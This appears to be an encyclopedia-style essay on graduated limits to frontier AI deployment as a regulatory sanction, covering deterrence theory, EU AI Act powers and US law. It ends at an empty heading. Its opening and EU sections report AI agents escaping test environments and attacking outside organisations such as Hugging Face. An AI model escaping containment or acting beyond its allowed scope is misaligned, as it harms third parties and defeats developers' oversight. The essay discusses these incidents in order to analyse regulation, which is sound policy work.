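# Graduated restriction of deployment scope as an enforcement tool for frontier AI

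## What does it mean to sanction an AI developer by narrowing deployment?

Graduated restriction of deployment scope is a way of enforcing safety rules against the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A regulator that found fault with a company would limit who may use its model, for what, with which abilities, how much and where, rather than ban it outright. The regulator would tighten or loosen those limits as the company's conduct or the danger changed. Drug regulators have long restricted risky medicines in a similar way, but for AI the method exists mostly in proposals.

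Narrowing deployment gives another option to a regulator whose only strong measure would otherwise be a ban. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counted more than a billion active users in July 2026. By February, the company counted more than nine million paying business users who relied on ChatGPT for work, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Shutting the product down would punish these users along with the company, but doing nothing would show other developers that a breach has no consequences.

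A lawsuit now before a California court shows how the problem can arise. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and technical reports that followed the attack.

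The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, an end to the alleged public nuisance and civil penalties. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. Counting misled customers instead could produce a far higher total. The injunction is the open-ended part of the request, because a judge who granted one would have to decide exactly what OpenAI must stop doing. A regulator with its own powers would face the same question.

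### Models and the ways people reach them

A developer is the company that trains a model, and a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that could also pose severe risks to public safety, but concedes that this wording is too imprecise for regulatory use.

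Lawmakers have tended to rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, show that this measure can miss highly capable models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better the more computing time it had for each answer. The smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding, yet its training almost certainly fell short of the 10²⁶ operations set as the threshold in a California bill that year. A developer could therefore escape a restriction based on training compute by moving customers to a smaller model of equal ability.

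How much a regulator can narrow deployment depends on how people reach the model. With hosted access, the developer keeps the model on computers that it owns or rents, and users send requests over the internet through a chatbot or a programming interface. Whoever runs the service can refuse any request, but that may not be the developer. Ansari distinguishes the developer from the deployer (who runs the service), the end user (who sends the requests), and the fine-tuner (who retrains the model or builds tools around it). A cloud company that resells a model is a deployer, so an order that bound only the developer could leave the model available through that company.

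Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers set during training) and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can also remove the model's built-in safeguards, although controls on an outside platform may survive. Narrowing deployment is therefore an option for hosted models, but for open-weight models only before their release.

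A developer's own staff and agents can also use a model internally, and the public may never see it. The California case is largely about this kind of use. According to the state, OpenAI puts safeguards into its released models but deliberately leaves them out, or removes them, while it experiments. If so, limiting ChatGPT's customers would cost OpenAI money without restricting the activity that led to the attack. Anderljung and colleagues had already observed that internal use and small-scale testing make development hard to distinguish from deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for government approval of frontier models, puts unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, first among its enforcement problems. To restrict internal use, a regulator has to count the developer's own staff and agents among the model's users.

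### The five dimensions of deployment scope

Deployment scope means who can use a developer's model, for what purposes, where, how much, and with which capabilities. A regulator can narrow any of these without changing the others.

| Dimension | Example of a restriction |
|---|---|
| Users | Only customers whose identity and profession the developer has checked may use the model (verified access). |
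| Uses | Customers may write software with the model but may not let it operate water or power systems. |
| Capabilities | The developer switches off the model's ability to browse the web and run code on its own; ordinary chat continues. |
| Volume | Each customer may run no more than ten agents at a time. |
| Place | The developer stops serving the model in one country. |

Some ways of narrowing deployment already appear in bills and proposals. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Throttling would limit the volume of use. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a limit on place, enforced through an industry body under government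 supervision, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Cloud hosts and resellers could not offer a foreign model in the United States until that body had certified the American version. Limits on users have a precedent in banks' identity checks, but Ansari warns that checks suited to a few large customers renting computers for months would have to handle a great many small requests, many of them from other programs.

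Restrictions on uses are easily confused with restrictions on capabilities, but they fail in different ways. If a regulator forbids customers from using a model to break into networks, the model can still do it, and the rule works only as far as customers obey or someone catches them. If the developer blocks the ability itself, a hospital's security staff can no longer use the model to test their own network. Restricting the capability only for some users reduces this trade-off. For example, the developer might block it for the public but keep it for verified security professionals.

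A graduated restriction limits deployment scope in steps that tighten or loosen with the developer's conduct or the risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a mild form, in which a regulator dissatisfied with a model's test results could demand further tests, more safeguards or more training before deciding whether to allow its release. The most severe form is revocation, which ends permission to offer the model at all.

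A regulator can revoke a permission only if developers need one, and the idea of requiring one for frontier models was worked out in detail in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that a developer might need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and would keep the licence by showing that it met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. They added a possible second licence for development, because a model can be stolen before release or used internally by its developer. Either licence could apply to the activity or to the company. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI activities, and feared that it would overburden developers at the time. *Certified Safe* added an idea more relevant to partial restrictions, a "deployment card" that would set out the conditions under which a firm could legally deploy its model.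 The MONITOR Act, a new bill in the US Congress from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### Sanction, precaution and staged release

The same limit on a model's deployment can be a sanction, a precaution, or part of a staged release. A regulator imposes a sanction because a developer broke a duty, and takes a precaution because a product is risky, whether or not anyone is at fault. In a staged release, the developer itself chooses to start with a small group of users and widen access later.

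Suppose a regulator restricts a model that is very good at finding software security flaws to verified security professionals because the developer undertook to monitor the model continuously and did not. (Headwaters Wire reports that California has made a similar allegation, that OpenAI failed to set up the monitoring its own safety policy called for.) The regulator has to prove that the developer had this duty and breached it. How dangerous the model is may affect the severity of the sanction, but it does not determine whether the developer is guilty. The restriction can last for a period that fits the seriousness of the breach, even after the developer fixes the monitoring. The exit condition, which the developer must meet before the regulator lifts the restriction, concerns the developer's conduct. For example, an outside auditor might have to confirm six months of working monitoring.

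Now suppose that the developer did everything right, but tests show that the model finds software flaws faster than software makers can fix them. To restrict deployment, the regulator needs evidence that the model is dangerous, but doesn't need to show that the developer was at fault. The restriction should last as long as the danger does, and it may end because the software makers have caught up, even if the developer has changed nothing. If the limit was instead the company's own staged release from the start, nobody has to prove anything, and the company can open the model to everyone as soon as a rival launches a competing product.

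The difference between a precaution and a sanction matters when only one problem has been fixed. If the software makers finish their fixes after three months but the developer's monitoring is still broken, a precaution should end and a sanction should continue. An order that gives no reason doesn't establish which it is, and a court reviewing it has little to test.

A restriction can hardly deter developers who cannot tell what conduct would have avoided it, and American practice in 2026 has had this weakness. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI policy, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". Thomas recounts that the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, after informal negotiations. A developer in such negotiations may learn what will end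 its restriction, but other developers do not learn how to avoid one.

Proposed schemes also mix grounds that involve fault with grounds that don't. Under *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a regulator could suspend or revoke a system's certificate after a serious incident, on finding the developer's evidence inaccurate or incomplete, when the system changes beyond its approved scope, or when regulators update their thresholds. An unapproved change looks like a breach, but a new threshold involves no fault, and an incident may or may not involve any. *The Last Vote* (2025) comes closer to a graduated scheme, based on a risk score for each AI application. Above 0.6, a safety committee may require impact assessments, restrict capabilities or order audits, and above 0.8 it may suspend deployment temporarily. The paper calls this graduated enforcement, but the steps are precautions because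 they rise with the application's risk, not with the developer's behaviour. The emergency power in the Kill Switch bill is also a precaution. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) is a safety program that the US Food and Drug Administration can require for a risky drug in addition to labelling. The strictest programs restrict how doctors prescribe the drug, pharmacies dispense it or patients use it. REMS are the most studied comparison for AI because they have kept risky products on the market under partial restrictions for years. Because they are precautions, they can provide more evidence about whether such limits work and what burdens they impose than about whether they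 deter misconduct.

### One model or the whole company

A regulator must also decide whether to restrict only the model at issue or the developer's later models as well. Thomas gives a mild example of each: extra testing for a borderline model, and stricter monitoring for a company that offends repeatedly.

Restricting one model is a suitable response to a defect in that model, but less suitable for a failure of management, because a company that did not monitor its last model may not monitor its next one either. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers as businesses, since much of the risk comes from their conduct as a whole, including how they guard technical secrets and whether they watch for sabotage by insiders. They address whom the rules should bind rather than how to punish a breach, but their argument also applies to penalties for procedural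 breaches.

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini, released only a few months after the full-size o1, matched it in mathematics and coding. A year-long restriction on o1 alone would have cost the company little once customers could switch to the newer model.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes sanctions that apply to the whole company. Developers that failed to publish small research versions of their models could face fines, public notices of non-compliance or a temporary suspension of future releases. A narrower order could allow a developer to release its next model, but only to verified users for the first few months.

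Either version restricts products in which nobody has found a defect, including some that do not yet exist. The regulator cannot rely on tests of those products, so it has to rely on the developer's record, and proof of the original breach matters much more. The regulator must also define the company carefully. Thomas would let the supervising agency designate, case by case, new firms that are plainly structured to evade the rules, and an order against a developer would need a similar provision for subsidiaries and successors.

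## Why might a partial restriction deter better than a threatened ban?

A restriction on one model, or even on a whole company, hurts a developer less than a ban would, but it can deter better if regulators are more likely to impose it. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, measured deterrence, as a first approximation, by multiplying the punishment by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as an expected punishment of $100. If regulators punished everyone they caught, the harshest punishment would always deter most. In practice they hesitate to use a punishment that would harm many bystanders, and a developer that knows this can discount the threat.

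### The pyramid of sanctions

Under responsive regulation, a regulator chooses how severely to treat a firm based on how the firm behaves. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) arranges sanctions in a pyramid. Most enforcement happens at the base, where officials try to persuade the firm to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes, then temporarily suspends the firm's licence or shuts its plant, and finally revokes the licence. Limits on an AI developer's deployment scope would add several steps below suspension.

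The regulator also moves back down once the firm complies. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow this from the game theory strategy tit for tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it until it complies again. A firm that expected the same treatment whether or not it reformed would have little reason to reform. Escalation also discourages stalling. A firm can save money by negotiating instead of complying if the penalty stays the same during talks, but not if the penalty grows while it holds out.

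Ayres and Braithwaite argue that taking a television station off the air is politically impossible and morally unacceptable for all but the most extraordinary offences, so stations have little reason to fear a regulator with no other real power. English criminal courts offer some evidence that people hold back from punishments they consider excessive. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied verdicts at the Old Bailey in London from 1772 to 1871, a period in which Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another. Juries became more likely to convict once the punishment was milder, and the change was large and permanent. Although regulators differ from jurors, an official deciding whether to cut off a product that millions of people use faces a similar choice.

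Ayres and Braithwaite would still keep the ban at the top of the pyramid. They describe some Australian agencies that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or revoking broadcasting licences, but hardly ever used them and seldom prosecuted anyone. In their view, a severe final sanction lets a regulator do most of its work by persuasion. They acknowledge that the data do not settle this, because the study could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. The threat of an unused power may be working, or firms may have stopped believing that the regulator would use it.

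### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a developer can gain $200 million by skipping a safety duty, and the regulator detects 75% of such breaches. The regulator can either ban the model or restrict it, for instance by limiting its most dangerous abilities to verified users.

| | Ban | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | $1bn | $0.7bn |
| Cost to users | $5bn | $0.3bn |
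| Net effect on the public | –$4bn | +$0.4bn |
| Share of detected breaches that lead to it | 2% | 80% |
| Cost to the developer when it happens | $3bn | $400m |
| Expected cost to the developer of a breach | $45m | $240m |

The expected cost of each penalty is the chance of detection, times the chance that the regulator then imposes the penalty, times its cost to the developer. For the ban, that is 0.75 × 0.02 × $3 billion, or $45 million. For the restriction, it is 0.75 × 0.80 × $400 million, or $240 million. Only the restriction has an expected cost above the $200 million the developer stands to gain. The ban would be seven and a half times as expensive for the developer, but the regulator is forty times as likely to impose the restriction.

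The result depends heavily on the assumption that the regulator bans the model after only 2% of detected breaches. At 9%, the threat of a ban would deter too, and at 11% it would deter more than the restriction. The regulator could easily become this willing to ban a more dangerous model. If the ban averted $10 billion of harm and the restriction still averted only $0.7 billion, the ban would leave the public $5 billion better off, and the regulator would have good reason to impose it. If it did so after half of detected breaches, the expected cost to the developer would be more than $1.1 billion, and the ban would both deter breaches and protect the public better than the restriction.

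The restriction can also fail by itself. It no longer deters if the regulator detects fewer than about 63% of breaches, if the regulator imposes it on fewer than two-thirds of the breaches it detects, or if it costs the developer less than about $333 million, as it might if customers could move to another of the developer's models. Better detection would help the ban little, because the regulator would still be unwilling to impose it. Even if the regulator caught every breach, the ban's expected cost to the developer would rise only to $60 million.

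*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a data-protection law. In its example, a company can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance or risk a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Complying is the better choice once the chance that a breach occurs and is punished exceeds about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

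Such calculations assume that companies decide whether to comply by weighing gains against losses. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, note that Australia and other countries sharply raised their penalties for cartels on the same assumption. Braithwaite's fieldwork suggests it may not always hold. For-profit nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted, and managers said they did so because it was the law or because the change was good for residents. An AI developer with similar motives might comply after a warning, and a regulator that started with punishment could lose that goodwill.

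### Keeping something in reserve

Graduated sanctions also give a firm that has already broken a rule a reason not to do something worse, which economists call marginal deterrence. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. Likewise, a developer that faced a ban for reporting an incident late would have nothing more to lose by hiding the incident. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, later modeled a regulator that monitors all acts at the same rate. They found that the expected penalty for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should go unpunished.

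American air-pollution enforcement shows how valuable a graduated system may be. The Environmental Protection Agency designates repeat offenders as high priority violators, who face more inspections and higher fines. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that received this status in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. Its fine for another small release the next year was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013, after it made two investments in pollution control.

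*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated the value of the EPA's escalating penalties. It used more than 2.3 million quarterly records from industrial plants to model when a plant would invest in cleaner equipment, then simulated fines that did not escalate. Pollution damage rose by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and holding damage constant took 519% more in fines. Steeper escalation than the EPA already used would have added little. These results are simulated, since the EPA never abandoned escalation, and its penalties were fines and inspections rather than limits on what a plant could sell. They support making punishment depend on a firm's record, whatever form the punishment takes.

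### Restrictions compared with fines

If deterrence were the only aim, a fine would often be better than a restriction. A $400 million fine, imposed as often as the restriction in the example, would deter the developer equally well without taking the model from anyone. Fines can also be larger. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) lists the heaviest penalty under the EU's AI Act as €35 million or 7% of global revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a 7% fine would be $700 million, with an expected cost of $420 million at the example's rates of detection and use.

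A fine and a restriction also differ in who bears the loss. A fine falls first on the company's owners, and the government can spend the money on something useful. Users pay only if the company can recover the fine through higher prices. Stigler observed that the costs of economic regulation, including firms' legal defence, fall on consumers as well as owners. Under the restriction in the example, users lose $300 million directly and the government receives nothing. Rivals may gain some of the customers, which is good for the public only if their models are at least as safe.

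A developer can pay a fine and keep running the model as before, whereas the restriction averts $0.7 billion of harm even if the developer is indifferent to money. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish sanctions that deter, by changing what a firm expects to gain, from sanctions that incapacitate, by taking away its means of doing harm. They wanted regulators to have both because some firms do not respond rationally to penalties. A partial restriction incapacitates only to the extent that it covers the dangerous activity. If the danger comes from the developer's internal experiments, limiting public access works much like a fine, except that users share the loss.

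A fine is the better sanction for a breach that is over, such as a late report, and a restriction is better for one that still puts the public at risk. A regulator could also fine the developer for the breach and restrict the model until the developer fixes the fault.

### Objections to graduated restrictions

A developer that knows what a breach will cost may decide to pay. If skipping the duty in the example were worth $300 million, an expected cost of $240 million would not stop it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that stating a penalty can turn a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation, though they tested AI agents, not companies. The regulator can respond by making repeat breaches more expensive. A second restriction that cost the developer $800 million would raise the expected cost to $480 million. A restriction that lasts until the developer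 meets an exit condition is also harder to budget for than one with a fixed end date. Neither measure prevents a company from obeying the wording of an order while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* attributes the temptation to do this to the AI Act's combination of high compliance costs and heavy fines.

Regulators may also choose a partial restriction because it is convenient, even when the facts call for a ban. Baldwin and Black (2008) explain in *Really Responsive Regulation* that officials often fail to escalate because they may lack the resources or evidence, or fear the political consequences and the reaction of business. In the original example, this would hardly affect deterrence. Using both sanctions at the stated rates would give the developer an expected cost of $285 million, and giving up bans would remove only $45 million of it. But if a ban would avert $10 billion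 of harm, settling for the restriction would fail to prevent $9.3 billion of it.

Baldwin and Black argue that, for potentially catastrophic risks, the regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid. This is a fair criticism of a rule that enforcement always starts at the bottom, but a graduated scheme does not need that rule. The law can allow the regulator to skip steps, provided that it weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each step.

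The pyramid also works best when regulator and firm deal with each other repeatedly. Baldwin and Black note that in some industries these encounters are too rare, and Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking offender the regulator will meet only once. Frontier AI meets this condition better than most industries because a few large companies release new models every few months and need to stay on workable terms with governments. But repeated dealings do not help if the first serious breach is a catastrophe.

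It is hard for a regulator to know what a developer intends. According to Baldwin and Black, starting with persuasion wastes effort on firms that are unlikely to listen, but a regulator has to know which firms those are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators of frontier AI have limited expertise and limited access to information. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that tit for tat responds to conduct, so the regulator need not guess whether money or conscience drives a company. This is only partly convincing, because the regulator still has to find out whether the company is complying. A developer might report that its monitoring works again when it does not, so the regulator would need its own inspectors or independent auditors to check before it loosens a restriction.

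Adjusting a restriction according to how well a firm cooperates can also be unfair. Baldwin and Black report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that an uncooperative firm may be penalized more heavily for a trivial breach than a cooperative firm is for widespread harm. A regulator could reduce this problem by basing the initial restriction on the seriousness of the breach and considering cooperation only when deciding whether to tighten or loosen it.

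### Tests of responsive regulation

Many regulators have adopted the theory, but that is weak evidence that it works. In *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, Ivec and Braithwaite (2015) catalogued dozens of examples, from tax offices to aviation authorities, but did not evaluate whether any had succeeded. They also found it difficult to tell which agencies had put the principles into practice and which had only endorsed them.

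Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, tried to measure responsive regulation in practice, using data on how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces the law. The wider project drew on a survey of nearly 1,000 larger Australian businesses and on interviews with ACCC staff, lawyers and business people, according to the University of Melbourne's *Related Projects*. Nielsen and Parker measured how firms perceived the regulator's reactions and counter-reactions throughout investigation and enforcement. They tested two versions of the theory, one based on tit for tat and the other on restorative justice, which relies on dialogue and on repairing the harm.

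The study found little evidence that regulators used tit for tat. Where they did, there was a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour as the theory predicts, but none that it changed their attitudes. The restorative approach had clearer effects on attitudes but did not affect behaviour as predicted. The study relied on firms' perceptions, and a company may not notice, or may not admit, that a regulator has rewarded it for cooperating. Even so, the results are a warning for AI regulation, because a law that creates intermediate sanctions does not guarantee that officials will use them, and a developer has little reason to fear the next step of a pyramid if the regulator seldom takes it.

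## Who can restrict the use of a frontier model today?

The European Union's AI Act already allows a partial restriction, which is a step between a fine and a ban. The European Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model limit the model's availability in the EU, and can fine a developer that refuses. The United States has no equivalent statute for AI. Its federal government has used export controls instead, and California has asked a court for an injunction.

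### The EU's powers, step by step

The European Commission, not national regulators, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The office can demand documents under Article 91. If these do not settle whether a developer is complying, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after the Act's scientific panel has raised an alert. In either case, the office does not need to prove a breach first.

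Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can receive the model's parameters, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The Commission could use this access to check a developer's claim that its safeguards work again before loosening a restriction.

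The Commission can then request measures. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may ask a developer to:

- comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it.

Article 93 sets no specific condition for restricting a model, only the general one that a measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it lets the Commission restrict a model as a sanction for a breach or as a precaution against a danger, even without an evaluation. A court might demand more, since EU law also requires measures to be proportionate.

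The Commission's power to order compliance covers only Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act, which deal with matters such as technical documentation, copyright policy and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most for dangerous models, including assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. The Commission could fine a developer that neglected one of these duties. To change the developer's conduct, however, it would have to evaluate the model and find a serious systemic risk, or use its power to restrict the model.

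The Act does not define restricting availability. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) suggests that certain versions or functions of a model might be unavailable in the EU. The wording also seems broad enough to cover limits on who can use a model, such as giving only verified users access to its most dangerous abilities. It does not seem to cover internal use, because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it to the EU market in the course of business.

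Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke it. For example, a developer might offer to limit its model's hacking abilities to verified security professionals. The Commission would get a partial restriction quickly and without having to prove fault, but a settlement that finds no fault does little to deter other developers.

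The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments, if the decision rested on false information or if the systemic risk changes significantly. Neither Article 93 nor the implementing regulation sets a time limit or a condition for lifting a restriction, so the Commission would have to write one into each decision.

### Fines and procedural rights

A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, giving misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation. The Act's better-known 7% maximum is for prohibited uses of AI.

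In the worked example above, this lower ceiling would limit the fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue to $300 million. At the example's rates of detection and punishment, the expected fine would be $180 million, too little to deter a breach worth $200 million. The $400 million restriction would deter the breach if the developer obeyed it, but the fine for disobeying might be only another $300 million. The Commission could presumably fine a company again if it kept disobeying. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would solve the problem, but it sets no rate for them. The ceiling is less of a weakness for the biggest companies, since Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent.

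The Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent conduct. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It can also review all the Commission's other decisions under the Act, according to the Act's preamble (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*).

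A developer facing a restriction has different protections. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, Article 94 borrows them from Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which covers products such as toys and machinery. The authority must state the exact grounds for its measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the measure is taken, unless the matter is too urgent. The stated grounds should show whether the restriction is a sanction or a precaution.

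In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings for a fine. The implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning the evidence points to one at first sight. Since this power includes a complete block, it should also allow milder restrictions. However, a developer could challenge the power's legal basis, because the regulation rests on two provisions of the Act that authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining procedures, and neither mentions interim bans.

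### What the Commission has done since 2 August 2026

The Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Few frontier models fall under this later deadline, because developers replace them quickly.

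According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission's first tool of choice is still technical talks with developers, and it keeps its formal powers, including the new ones, for when talks are not enough. These talks resemble the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Cornelißen reports that more than 30 developers received them, mainly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the Commission said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

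In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both attacked outside organisations during tests. By late November it had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to them. The Commission had therefore not requested an Article 93 measure from either company, and there is no public sign of one against any other developer.

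Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission would use them to decide on a fine, but it can restrict a model without opening one first.

The legal case is uncertain because the Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether it covers models that escape from a test environment. If the Commission lost this argument, it could not punish the two companies for how they run their tests, but it could still act on dangers in the models they sell.

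The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since published an open letter, summarised by Uuk, urging the EU to follow its questions with evaluations, market removal and fines where needed.

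The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that it may open investigations quickly but take longer to impose penalties. It opened proceedings against X within months of new rules taking effect in August 2023, but Christoph notes that none of its early platform cases led to a fine in the first year. Four months without a restriction is therefore weak evidence that the Commission will never impose one. But without an example, nobody yet knows how the Commission would design a partial restriction or whether a developer would obey it.

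### What American authorities can order

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and all three rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

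SB 53 does not give any official the power to limit who uses a model or for what purpose, and the New York and Illinois acts appear not to either. According to ARI, the state laws also do not guarantee that a developer's safety framework is adequate. A state can punish a company for failing to publish a framework, but it has no standard of its own for judging whether a model is too dangerous for general use.

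A developer's own published framework could still restrict how a model is used. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, so a company that promised to limit a model under certain conditions could be penalized for breaking that promise. The penalty would be small, however. In the worked example, a $1 million fine would have an expected cost of $600,000, against a gain of $200 million.

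California's suit against OpenAI relies on a court instead of a regulator. The state seeks an injunction and an order to abate the alleged public nuisance, either of which could restrict what OpenAI does. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation, which matches the one in California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute that lets courts make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unlawful business practice.

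A judge could, in principle, bar OpenAI from testing dangerous models without specified safeguards while leaving ChatGPT unaffected. Such an order would partially restrict the internal activity that led to the attack, which the EU's power over market availability does not seem to cover. But the state would first have to win the case or persuade the judge to act before trial, and the order would not bind other developers. The judge would also have to supervise technical safeguards without a regulator's staff.

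At the federal level, most arrangements are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so that the government could review the models for cybersecurity and national security risks. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, so developers hold no licence under it that the government could narrow or revoke.

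In practice, developers may have less choice about joining the voluntary review than the order implies. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, although Anthropic had given the government an early look at its new model. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of such controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the review. However, cooperating does not guarantee that a developer will avoid a restriction.

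The White House accord of September 2026 added voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Auditors might discover a breach, but the commitments are voluntary, so the accord itself gives officials no power to restrict a model in response.

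### Where the American proposals put partial restrictions

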